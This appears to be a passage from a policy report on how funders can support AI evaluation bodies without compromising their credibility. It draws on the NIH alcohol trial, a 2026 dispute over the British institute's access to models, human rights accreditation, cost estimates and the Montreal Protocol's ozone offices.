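A foundation usually has no product being tested, but it may have other interests. The OpenAI Foundation held about a quarter of OpenAI after the company reorganised in October 2025, so its grants raise much the same credibility concerns as company money. Other foundations have strong views about which dangers matter most. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics complained that the fellows would draw attention to distant catastrophes and away from harm AI was already doing. A body that tested only for the dangers its sponsor cared about could report every result honestly and still give a lopsided picture of the risks.

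In the United States, several groups want Congress to create a charity that would raise private money for NIST, the agency that houses the American evaluation body. Four senators introduced a bill to do this, the *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025*, on 1 April 2025. An earlier version had passed the House science committee in 2024. As of February 2026, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page listed no further action on the 2025 bill.

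The main argument for a foundation is that it can do things NIST can't. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that NIST can't match private salaries and is slow to hire and fund work. It proposes that a foundation pay fellows closer to industry rates and place them inside the agency. It also argues that a charity under congressional oversight would be more accountable than a private fellowship programme, which is a good answer to the complaints about Open Philanthropy's fellows. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* adds that a foundation could quickly pay for tests of new AI systems.

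Foundations attached to other research agencies have raised on average $67 for every $1 of federal support, according to the Institute for Progress. The EPIC bill would let NIST give its foundation between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year, which at the same ratio would bring in about $34 million to $84 million, compared with the American evaluation body's yearly ceiling of $10 million. The average is a poor forecast, though, because it includes exceptional appeals, such as the one that raised nearly $600 million for the foundation for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation* (Langevin, 2024) puts the lifetime total of the agriculture department's foundation at only $124 million.

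A foundation that raised a lot of money could leave the testers more dependent on donors than on Congress. The Institute for Progress says private money should not replace public money, but the bill has no provision to prevent that. The House Appropriations Committee has already proposed a large cut to NIST's budget, and a member who wanted a deeper cut could cite the foundation's income as a reason.

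Donors have also been accused of trying to influence what similar foundations pay for. The Federation of American Scientists cites an allegation that the National Football League tried to influence which researchers would run a brain disease study that the league was funding through the foundation for the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH ended up paying for the study itself, which it could do only because it had its own money. The federation also mentions criticism of the CDC's foundation for taking money from Coca-Cola for work on obesity and diet.

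The EPIC bill deals with some of these risks in detail:

- The foundation must publish the source of every gift and any restrictions on its use, and have its accounts audited every year.
- NIST's director sits on the board without a vote, and no employee of the Commerce Department may be a voting member.
- Board members and staff must stay out of decisions that would affect their own financial interests, or those of a relative or a prospective employer.
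- Nobody at the foundation may exercise administrative control over a federal employee.
- Its bylaws must set "appropriate limits" on donors' power to choose how the foundation uses their money and who receives it.

The bill sets no cap on what one donor may give and does not bar gifts from companies whose models NIST tests. The ban on controlling federal employees does not cover guest researchers, who are not federal employees but may receive stipends, housing and health insurance from the foundation. An AI company could give to the foundation, which could pay a fellow who helps to test that company's model. A strict board could refuse the gift, because the bill says the foundation's activities must not "compromise, or appear to compromise" the integrity of a government programme. But the bill also asks for a plan to make the foundation financially self-sustaining within five years, so the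 board would be under pressure to accept large gifts. The Federation of American Scientists wants stricter rules that would give donors no authority over projects and require them to declare any interest in a project they want to fund.

### The alcohol trial that NIH ended

An NIH study of moderate drinking shows how an agency can lose its credibility even when industry money reaches it through a foundation. Researchers planned to recruit about 7,800 people aged 50 or over, assign them at random to have one drink a day or none, and follow them for about six years, mainly to test whether moderate drinking prevents heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Five drinks companies, including Anheuser-Busch InBev, Heineken and Diageo, pledged $67.7 million of the trial's expected cost of about $100 million, and NIH's alcohol institute was to add about $20 million.

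The companies gave their money to the Foundation for the NIH, a charity Congress created to raise private funds for the agency. The foundation passed it to the alcohol institute, which funded a team led by Kenneth Mukamal of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Officially, the companies never dealt with the scientists.

In March 2018, The New York Times reported that scientists and officials of the institute had pitched the study to the alcohol industry in 2013 and 2014 and suggested it might show that moderate drinking is healthy. NIH rules forbid employees to solicit donations. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, asked a working group of his advisory committee to investigate, and NIH stopped recruiting participants in May.

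The working group reported in June that institute staff had solicited the money, hidden their dealings from colleagues, and given Mukamal an advantage over other researchers who might have wanted the grant. The group thought the trial could show the benefits of drinking while missing the harms, because it was too small and too short to detect an increase in cancer. Collins ended the trial on 15 June 2018. By then it had enrolled 105 people, and NIH had spent about $4 million of its own share.

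The trial ended long before it had any results, so it never produced a biased one. But the officials had already promised the sponsors something in return, and even an honest finding that a daily drink protects the heart would have been hard to believe. The institute also relied on the drinks industry for two-thirds of the trial's budget, so it could not easily have redesigned the trial against the industry's wishes. Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew its support that June, shortly before the inquiry reported.

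A funder of AI tests could bias a study in the same way, by choosing the question without touching the data. Suppose an education company pays a body to measure whether its chatbot raises pupils' test scores over one term. The body may do this well and publish everything, but if the likely harm is that pupils write worse after three years of relying on the chatbot, the study would not detect it.

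### Foreign states

Money from a foreign state raises the suspicion that the body answers to that state. How strong the suspicion is depends on who gives the money and what the body does with it. The Canadian and Australian AI institutes both support the British Alignment Project, and this seems to have caused little controversy. Canada and Australia are close allies of Britain, and the money pays for research by outsiders. If the United States paid the salaries at an African institute that then declared a Chinese model unsafe, many readers would treat the finding as American policy. At the level of suspicion in the third row of the earlier table, a bad report that should have left readers 95 per cent sure of a fault would leave them only 74 per cent sure.

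Politicians at home can also use the money against the body. Georgia's 2024 law on foreign influence required non-governmental organisations and media that got more than 20 per cent of their funds from abroad to register as pursuing the interests of a foreign power. Ethiopia's 2009 law barred groups that raised more than 10 per cent of their money abroad from working on human rights, until parliament replaced it in 2019. Laws like these target private groups, so they would not normally apply to a state institute. But a minister who wants to dismiss the institute's audit of the welfare system can still accuse it of serving foreign interests.

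Foreign control does not require foreign money, as the British institute learned in September 2026.

### The September 2026 access episode

The American government had been tightening its control over new models for months. In June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

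On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior American official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*), and an unnamed British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

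Earlier that month the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Liam Byrne, who chairs a parliamentary committee, that the institute did not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. De Zoete added, however, that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

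On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King Charles, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives to talk (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal.

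Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It may have been longer, since neither government has said when the request took effect and Anthropic was already withholding Mythos 5.1 in early September. It may also have been narrower than the headlines suggested, since British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to any other model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

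The episode exposed the institute's dependence on others, though nobody has shown that it biased the institute's findings. It changed which models the institute could examine, and the institute's planned £60 million a year in public money could not prevent that. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". British testers now know that a finding that embarrasses Washington might lose them access to the next model. They may ignore this risk, but readers will find it harder to be sure that they do.

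A British law that compelled developers to hand over models might work against a reluctant company that sells in Britain. But if an American company's own government told it to wait, the company would have to disobey one government or the other.

A smaller country has even less bargaining power than Britain, whose minister reportedly had to lobby for the reversal. But the US government can't take back an open model that a body has already downloaded, or stop a health ministry from opening its own hospital software to auditors, so a body that mostly does this kind of testing is much less exposed to US decisions.

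### What human rights institutions show about formal safeguards

National human rights institutions are the closest thing to a large trial of written safeguards for independence. These state bodies investigate the state itself, for example by taking complaints about police violence. In 1993 the UN General Assembly adopted the Paris Principles, which set standards for them: a basis in law or the constitution, a broad mandate, members from different parts of society with secure terms, and enough money to have their own staff and premises and to be free of government financial control.

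National human rights institutions grade one another through their global alliance. Its accreditation committee has one member institution from each of four regions, and the UN human rights office acts as the secretariat. An applicant submits its founding law, budget and reports, and the committee also hears from civil society. Grade A means full compliance with the Paris Principles and B means partial compliance. An institution with an A can speak in its own right at the UN Human Rights Council and vote in the alliance. The committee reviews each institution every five years, or sooner if something goes wrong. Venezuela's institution dropped to B in 2016, after the committee doubted that it was independent of the government.

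Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram used statistics and case studies in *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017) and found that formal safeguards make these institutions much more effective, even in authoritarian countries and those moving towards democracy. The power to handle individual complaints was especially useful because it won the institutions broad public support.

One objection is that a government that writes a strong law might have tolerated a strong institution anyway, in which case the safeguards would be a sign of good intentions and do little themselves. Linos and Pegram's result for authoritarian countries weakens this objection, because some of those governments probably copied the international standard to please outsiders and then found that the institution used its powers. It does not remove the objection entirely, because authoritarian governments also differ in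 what they would tolerate. The record of nuclear regulators also supports the objection, since Japan's captured regulator passed an international review four years before the Fukushima disaster. Written safeguards seem worth having, but a funder should still check how the body behaves.

The finding about complaints suggests that an AI evaluation body could accept complaints from people wrongly rejected by welfare software. It would then have supporters at home when a minister tried to close it or a critic called it foreign. A body that tests only unreleased chatbots helps few people who would notice if it closed.

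The accreditation committee also advises that the state should pay an institution's core costs, and that foreign donors should do so only in rare cases, until the state can take over. In those cases, the money should support the institution's own priorities, and the institution should not need the government's permission to accept it. A funder of an AI body could adopt this rule unchanged, although in many countries the state pays nothing yet, so outside funding of core costs would be normal there.

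### Testing five safeguards

Funders usually rely on some combination of five safeguards: disclosure, a cap on each funder's contribution, keeping funders out of the choice of tests, guaranteed publication, and having several funders. The alcohol trial and the access episode failed in different ways, so together they are a hard test of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | Mainly protects against | Would it have saved the alcohol trial? | Would it have kept the British institute's access? |
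|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Unfounded suspicion | Only if it had covered meetings as well as money | No |
| Cap on each payer's share | Dependence | Yes, if it had limited the whole industry's share | No |
| Payers have no say in the tests | Actual bias | Yes, if anyone had enforced it | No |
| Guaranteed publication | Buried results | No, because the design was already in doubt | No |
| Several payers | Dependence | No, because all five companies sold alcohol | Only with developers outside American control |

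Disclosing funding is easy but protects credibility only weakly on its own. Drinks companies' support for an alcohol trial was public in 2017, but the scandal broke only when reporters learned how officials had sought the money. A body should therefore publish its contacts with funders about each project, as well as every gift of cash, staff, computing or credits.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when the guessers knew about this conflict, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough, so they ended up worse off than without disclosure. A laboratory game is very different from a public institute, but readers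 of AI test results would probably also struggle to judge how much to discount a sponsored report.

Caps on each funder's share need careful wording. If no funder could supply more than 20 per cent of a fund, OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project would be just over the limit and each of the other companies might be under it. But four companies with similar interests could still supply most of the money. A cap should therefore apply to each group of funders with a common interest as well as to each funder. It should count gifts in kind at replacement cost, because a body that loses free computing has to buy it at the market rate. A new institute with only two willing funders can't meet a 20 per cent limit, so its funders may do better to agree a date by which it must.

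**Separating payers from the choice of tests** protects best against actual bias, because the alcohol trial went wrong at the design stage. The body should choose its questions before it knows who will pay for each one, which is roughly how the first round of the Alignment Project worked. A funder may still read the test plan and decline to support it, for example because the plan rewards censorship, but it should decline openly and not offer a replacement plan. NIH staff broke an existing rule against soliciting, so someone outside the body should periodically check that the separation is real.

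The contract should **guarantee publication**. The body could send a payer or developer the draft 30 days ahead to correct errors of fact, then publish regardless of the reply. Weapons methods need a security exception, but the body can still announce that it ran the test and who decided to withhold the result. A developer may refuse access on these terms, and a body without legal powers must then choose between a test it can't publish and no test. It could accept some confidential tests if its annual report states how many it accepted. If half of its tests are confidential, readers should give less weight to the clean results it does publish.

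Having several payers reduces dependence only if they are likely to leave for different reasons. Suppose each payer has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year, so a body with one payer has a 10 per cent chance of losing all its funding. With five equal payers who decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves rises to 41 per cent, but the chance of losing three or more is under 1 per cent. This advantage disappears if a single event can make them all leave. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic received the same request from the same government. A mix of a home treasury, a foreign ministry, a foundation without AI shares and fees from buyers would be more stable than five companies, and a pooled fund is one way to combine them.

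None of the five safeguards would have secured the British institute's access to American models. A funder can measure this kind of exposure by asking the head of a body, for each supplier, which tests would stop within a month if that supplier left. The British institute would lose its tests of unreleased American models if the US government changed its mind again, but could continue its work on open models. A body that would stop everything should build up tests of open models and of the software its own government uses before it spends more on seeking developers' cooperation.

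## How to choose the form and channel of support

A funder that decides to help an evaluation body has to choose what to give and whom to pay. It can identify most of the risks by asking how easily someone could divert the support to another use, how easily the funder could withdraw it, and what the body would still have after the support ended.

Support that is easy to withdraw usually leaves little behind. If a funder cancels a computing account, the body that relied on it can no longer run its tests, but staff the funder has trained keep their skills, however they use them later. A funder should lean towards support it can withdraw if it mainly fears abuse, and towards lasting support if it mainly fears that the body will collapse.

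| Form | Could someone divert it? | Could the funder withdraw it? | What remains when it stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Easily, and it may free the government's own money for other uses | Yes, at the next instalment | Experienced staff, if the state takes over their pay |
| Staff on loan | Not easily, because they see what they are asked to do | Yes, within weeks | Whatever local colleagues learned |
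| Shared software | Easily, but anyone can already download it | No | The software, while someone maintains it |
| Computing credits | With some effort | Yes, and so can the company that gave them | Past results |
| Brokered model access | Yes, because staff can pass on results and methods | Yes, and so can the developer or its government | Past results |

### Cash and staff on loan

Cash is the only form of support that can pay the salaries of the body's own staff. Ukraine's nuclear regulator received foreign training and computers, but these didn't solve its problem of low pay. A separate bank account and a yearly audit can show where the funder's money went, but not whether the government has cut its own contribution and spent the savings elsewhere, so the funder should also check the government's contribution each year.

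Staff on loan bring skills that a new body can't hire. The most developed version is twinning, in which a strong institution works with a weaker one. The European Union has run a twinning programme since 1998, at first for countries preparing to join. An official from a member state works in the partner's offices for at least twelve months, and colleagues from home make shorter visits. In 2003 the European Court of Auditors judged it unrealistic to expect a single twinning project to produce a fully working institution.

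Visiting experts often find it quicker to do the work than to teach it. A funder can guard against this by agreeing that the visitor will lead the first test, share the second with local staff and only watch the third. If local staff can't run the third, the funder finds out while the visitor is still there to help.

The lender bears much of the burden of lending staff. Lending two testers for a year takes 2 per cent of the staff of a hundred-person institute, but a sixth of the staff of a twelve-person one. Visiting testers may be the first to notice misuse, but a ministry that suspects them of reporting home will keep them away from anything sensitive. The two sides should agree in writing, before the visitors arrive, what they will report and to whom.

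### Software, computing and model access

The British institute released Inspect, its testing software, in 2024. Inspect splits a test into a dataset of tasks, a solver that gives them to the model, and a scorer that grades the answers. A tester can replace one part and keep the others, so a Kenyan team could use the British code to run a model but write its own Kiswahili questions and scorer.

Because the software is free, the useful gift is an engineer's time to adapt it and keep it working. The body then keeps the locally written questions and scorers. A body should sometimes run a test with different software, such as Singapore's Moonshot, to avoid repeating errors in the code.

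Computing credits are the least durable form of support. Adan and colleagues compared the published terms of the programmes that supplied African projects and found that none offers long-term access that renews automatically. Amazon's research credits run in twelve-month cycles, and OpenAI decides at its own discretion whether to renew. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, depended on five short-term sources of money and computing, each with its own application.

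A funder can avoid much of this by paying the bill for a cloud account in the body's own name. The cloud company could still suspend the account, but it would be dealing with a paying customer. Buying machines gives the body even more control, but they age quickly and a ministry can move them to another department. Cheaper tests also help. AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, has a smaller edition that costs less to run.

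Most bodies don't need a broker to test models that are already on sale, because they can usually buy access like any other customer. A broker, such as a stronger institute or a friendly government, is useful for getting models before release or examining their internal workings. None of the twelve African projects documented access of either kind. A broker should try to get the body its own account, on terms that last several years and include a written renewal process. If the tests run on the broker's account, the body ends up writing tasks for someone else to run, as Kenya did in the joint exercises. Even a good agreement is fragile, as the British institute found when the White House intervened in September 2026.

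### What a small standing body costs

Suppose a body has twelve staff at an average of $90,000 each. It spends $0.5 million a year on computing and $0.3 million on security, and its overheads, such as rent, accounts and legal advice, add 20 per cent:

(12 × $0.09m + $0.5m + $0.3m) × 1.2 = $2.26m a year

Pay is the easiest assumption to test. The British institute's top salary for most staff is £145,000 (about $193,000), more than twice the average assumed here. In Kenya, the public pay commission set a cabinet minister's gross salary at about 957,000 shillings a month in 2023, or close to $90,000 a year. A government will find it hard to pay testers as much as ministers, but if it pays them much less, foreign companies that hire remote workers can take the best ones. The budgeted salary is therefore too low for London and probably too high for an ordinary civil service post in Nairobi.

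Testing costs vary even more. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts by AI agents, using nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or under $2 an attempt. At that price, $0.5 million would pay for twelve such runs. But long tasks such as the 32-step network attack use far more computing. If each attempt cost $100, 100 attempts by each of five models at ten such tasks would cost the full $0.5 million. A body that audits welfare software would need much less computing and more of its auditors' time.

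| Assumption changed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $2.26m |
| Average pay of $40,000 | $1.54m |
| Average pay of $193,000 | $3.74m |
| Computing at $1.5m | $3.46m |
| Overheads of 40 per cent | $2.63m |

The security figure is the hardest to check. It might cover one specialist, an isolated network and regular inspections, which would suit a body that holds benefit claimants' records. A body that keeps methods for extracting weapons knowledge from a model would need far more protection. A funder with this budget should exclude that work.

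The estimate also omits the director's time spent raising money and the extra first-year cost of recruiting staff and buying equipment. Even so, it comes to only a few million dollars a year, well below the American body's $10 million ceiling. The British institute spends about $800,000 per staff member, compared with $188,000 in this estimate, but its budget also covers grants to outside researchers.

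### Project grants and standing bodies

Most available grants are too small or too short for this budget. The largest award from the British Challenge Fund, £200,000, would fund the twelve-person body for about six weeks. The top of Coefficient Giving's usual range, $2 million a year, would nearly cover the budget, but for only one or two years at first.

Adan and colleagues conclude that project grants can pay for good single studies but are a poor way to fund a standing evaluator. All twelve of the African projects they examined relied on grants, credits or partnerships that would end. None documented a lasting combination of its own computing, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. A standing body has to retest a model whenever its developer updates it, and its staff get better at finding faults as they see more systems, but a project grant often ends before either can happen.

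None of the twelve projects had long-term funding, so they can't show whether it would have worked better. The case for long-term funding rests mostly on reasoning, which is sound but limited. A government could also misuse a well-funded permanent body for longer, so the case is strongest once a body has passed its first checks.

A funder can give long-term support by paying for only part of what a body needs. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record of dedicated computing. If the institute has none, $0.5 million a year for computing could fill the gap at less than a quarter of the cost of a whole body. The funder should first confirm with the institute's staff that computing is what they lack.

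### Paying the government, a university or a charity

The channel decides who controls the support once it leaves the funder.

| Channel | Who could divert the support? | Who could end it? | What remains when it stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | The ministry that runs the body | The ministry or the funder | A state body, if the treasury takes over |
| University or charity | Its managers, and ministers less easily | The funder, or a law on foreign money | Skilled people outside government |
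| Regional centre | The host country or its largest member | Any member or funder with a large share | One shared institution, with little in each country |
| Pooled fund | Whoever receives its grants | The funders acting together | Whatever its grants have built |
| UN fund | The agencies or governments it pays | Its donors and governing body | Whatever its grants have built |

Paying the government is the most direct way to build a national body, and the state is more likely to take over the salaries if the staff are already its employees. Paying the government is also the riskiest channel when the ministry in charge of the body works closely with the police. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Uganda, where police said that face-recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Activists feared that the police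 would misuse the cameras, given the government's human rights record.

A university can often publish more freely than a government office and may be able to pay above civil service rates. But it can't usually require a hospital or ministry to open its software to auditors, and its work won't necessarily strengthen the national body. A funder can deal with the second problem by requiring the university to train the body's staff or let them use its machines.

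Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry channel their support through universities. Their AI4D programme funds AI laboratories at public universities in sub-Saharan Africa. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* announces the twelfth laboratory, a hub on AI safety, peace and security at the University of Cape Town. The Global Center on AI Governance helps to lead the hub, which is the first of the twelve laboratories to concentrate on policy and governance.

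The same announcement introduces the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, worth over C$5 million. Google's charity, Google.org, and the philanthropic organisation Community Jameel joined the two public funders. The alliance will pay for research on which AI tools work in poorer countries and who benefits. Its findings may help a health ministry choose software, though Google will have helped pay for any finding about a Google product.

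The money reaches public institutions that evaluate AI, but IDRC names no state testing body among the recipients of either scheme. The Cape Town hub could train government testers if a funder asked it to and paid for the training. Where a government is likely to misuse a testing body, funding universities, as AI4D does, is probably the better model.

### A regional centre

Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute as part of a five-point plan that also includes an early warning system, tests in at least 25 African languages and a yearly forum at the African Union. In the data they use, only 26.8 per cent of African states showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Several members of the team work for the Global Center on AI Governance, so they may have an interest in who hosts the institute.

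No African country reportedly has a dedicated institute, although Kenya has been a member of the international network since its launch in 2024. The apparent conflict may come from different definitions of "dedicated". A funder should find out whether Kenya's team qualifies before paying for a regional centre, because that team might be the cheapest place to start one.

Five national bodies on the model budget would cost $11.28 million a year. One shared centre with 25 staff at $90,000 each, $1 million for computing, $0.5 million for security and 20 per cent overheads would cost $4.5 million a year. Each country would also keep a two-person office to deal with its own ministries. These offices would add $1.08 million for all five countries, bringing the total to $5.58 million, about half the cost of separate bodies.

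| Arrangement for five countries | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate bodies | 60 | $11.28m |
| One centre and five two-person offices | 35 | $5.58m |
| One centre and five six-person offices | 55 | $7.74m |

The first kind of centre would halve the cost. On these figures, it would be cheaper than separate bodies even if only three countries shared it. Developers would also deal with one institution instead of five, which might improve the centre's chances of getting access.

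It would lose mostly local work. A test of how an American chatbot answers in Kiswahili is useful in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so it makes sense to run it once. An audit of Uganda's welfare software is useful mainly in Uganda, and a two-person office couldn't do many. To do more, each country would need more auditors, and with the six-person offices in the last row the saving falls from about half to under a third. A funder should ask governments what they want tested before it accepts an estimate of what a centre will save.

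A centre also depends on countries to act on its findings. East Africa's joint medicines reviews, for example, depended on national licensing, which was slow. An AI centre might find a fault in a hospital's AI system but have no one in the health ministry who must reply. Each member government could name an official who has to answer the centre's reports by a fixed date.

Politics could also damage a centre, because members may argue over who hosts it, and a government that pays a third of the budget can threaten to leave if a report embarrasses it. But a centre in one country would be harder for another country's police to use, and it could publish findings that a small national body wouldn't dare to. A region whose governments differ strongly has more to gain from this independence but will find the centre harder to set up.

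### Pooled funds and the UN's Global Fund

A pooled fund suits the model budget well. Three funders could pay about $0.75 million a year each, and the body would write only one application and one set of reports. If one funder left, the others would have to cover the gap or the body would have to cut its costs by a third. Pools are slower to start because the funders first have to agree on rules. The most cautious member may also end up deciding what the body can test.

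The United Nations has had a pooled fund for digital matters since 2023. The Digital Cooperation Fund (2026) plans this year to support the UN's AI panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, help countries adopt digital public infrastructure such as identity and payment systems, and promote open-source software. Evaluation bodies are not among these priorities. Fees on money that passes through UN pooled funds are usually 1 per cent for management and about 7 per cent for the agency that carries out the work. On the model budget, they would total roughly $170,000 a year, nearly two testers' salaries.

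The larger proposal is the Global Fund for AI. The United Nations traces it to recommendations from an expert advisory body in September 2024. Governments then asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building that would add to existing UN funds, as the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records. His report listed several, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, including:

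- grants that depend on agreed results;
- joint financing with development banks;
- bonds that raise money now against donors' future pledges;
- debt forgiveness in exchange for spending on AI skills.

António Guterres is seeking $3 billion for a fund that would build "basic capacity" in developing countries, as he put it in a speech published by UN India. No government or company appears to have pledged any money. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so the fund will also need his successor's support.

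If the fund did reach $3 billion and set aside 1 per cent for testing, it could pay for thirteen bodies on the model budget for a year. But it would first have to add testing to its purposes. Grants that depend on results would also need better targets than UNODC's in Iran.

A government that would refuse American or Chinese money might accept money from a UN fund, and critics at home would find it harder to call the evaluation body foreign-run. But the UN's openness to every member state makes its decisions slow, a point that the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) makes about the UN's AI dialogue. A body that needs money for salaries next year should therefore look elsewhere. A fund that answered to every member state would probably also find it hard to turn down a government that was likely to misuse the help.

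### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO, which China launched in July 2026, offers training and cooperation. Eight more countries joined soon after the 29 founders, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Most of the 37 members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. WAICO has a decision-making council and a secretariat in Shanghai, and it operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

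SESEC lists three priorities. The first is to build capacity through exchanges, training and joint research. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, and the third is to support the UN's work on AI. Tsinghua CISS (2026), a research centre at a Beijing university, says the launch included 5,000 specialised training places for developing countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) adds that the organisation aims to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair.

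None of these accounts mentions grants or names a public evaluation body that will receive help. The training could still be valuable. If 1 per cent of the places went to people who test AI, that would be 50 people, four times the staff of the model body. They would also keep their skills after any dispute with Beijing.

SESEC leaves open whether members will keep their own approaches or adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. This matters for testing because a Chinese course could teach evaluators to reward a model for refusing political questions. British and American training also spreads its own methods and priorities, such as a focus on the most advanced models.

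Kenya belongs to both the Chinese organisation and the international network of institutes, so its testers could learn from both and compare them. A Western funder that made Kenya choose between them might lose the chance to work with the network's only African member. The funder would do better to read the Kenyan institute's test questions.

### Money for AI that bypasses testing

Much more money is going into spreading AI in poorer countries than into checking it. The Gates Foundation has promised $1 billion over two years, with about $400 million each for education and health, and $100 million each for farming and language data, according to an Associated Press report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*). The language data could indirectly help testers, who also need good material in languages such as Yoruba. The Emirates Foundation's white paper, as summarised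 by Khaleej Times, lists independent evaluation among the gaps that philanthropy should fill.

The United Arab Emirates has a $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa, which helps its exporters sell there and can include loans to governments that buy from them. Over 10 per cent of the money was in use by November, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are also starting to implement their AI 10 Billion Initiative, first in five countries (Whitehead, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, 2026).

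A lender could set aside 1 per cent of a programme's budget for the borrowing country's evaluation body and write the auditors' right to examine each system into the purchase contract. The body would then have both the money to test the software and permission to inspect it. One per cent of a $1 billion programme would run the model body for more than four years. The lender would have to hold the money itself, because a body paid by the exporter would be testing its own sponsor's products.

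## How to set conditions and tell real capacity from its appearance

Funders often pay in tranches, instalments that they release when the recipient meets stated conditions. They want the conditions to make a testing body better at its work, but a body can often meet them just by looking better. International support for national ozone offices has mostly avoided this problem for more than thirty years, while donors to anti-corruption agencies have often run into it.

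### How the Multilateral Fund pays for ozone offices

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, requires countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and aerosols. Rich members pay into a Multilateral Fund that covers the extra costs this imposes on poorer members. By June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries and paid out $3.9 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

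Since 1992 the fund has also paid for national ozone offices, usually a few officials in an environment ministry. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), a report by the treaty's technical advisers, puts the total at about $210 million for about 146 countries. That is 5 per cent of everything the fund has approved, or about $42,000 a year per country on average. Grants are now at least $60,000 a year, and TEAP expects the offices to need $44.9 million for 2027 to 2029, or roughly $100,000 a year each. The twelve-person AI body costed earlier would need over twenty times as much. An ozone office is cheap because it has no laboratory. Its staff license imports, draft rules, keep records and help to train customs officers.

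One of four international agencies manages each country's grant. Every three years (two until recently), the country reports on the last phase and submits a plan for the next one. The fund's executive committee, where rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats, then decides on renewal. The committee has sometimes given a country in breach of the treaty funding for one year instead of the full term.

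Each country must also report every year how much of each controlled chemical it made, imported and exported. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes none, imports 100 tonnes and re-exports 10 has consumed 90. The ozone office usually compiles these figures, and a country that fails to report them breaches the treaty.

The fund attaches tighter conditions to its larger projects. Under the standard agreement for phasing out HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses, a country gets its next tranche if it has kept within its yearly limits and used a reasonable part of the previous tranche. An independent checker must confirm the consumption figures, though each year the fund checks only a sample of the countries that use little. If a country exceeds its limit, the committee can cut the payment by a fixed sum for each kilogram over. Before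 the final tranche, the government must also describe the rules that will restrict HCFCs from 2030 to 2040.

### What the offices contributed

TEAP calls this support instrumental in the phase-out and credits the offices with continuity and policy leadership. But TEAP works for the treaty, and it doesn't compare countries with and without an office. That comparison would be difficult because nearly every eligible country got an office.

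Two other things pushed consumption down. The treaty bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which gave governments a strong reason to join, and chemical companies developed affordable substitutes. Nobody knows how much more of the chemicals countries would have used without the offices. But the offices were still needed to license importers and count tonnes, and the best argument for them is that without their figures nobody could tell whether a country was keeping its promises.

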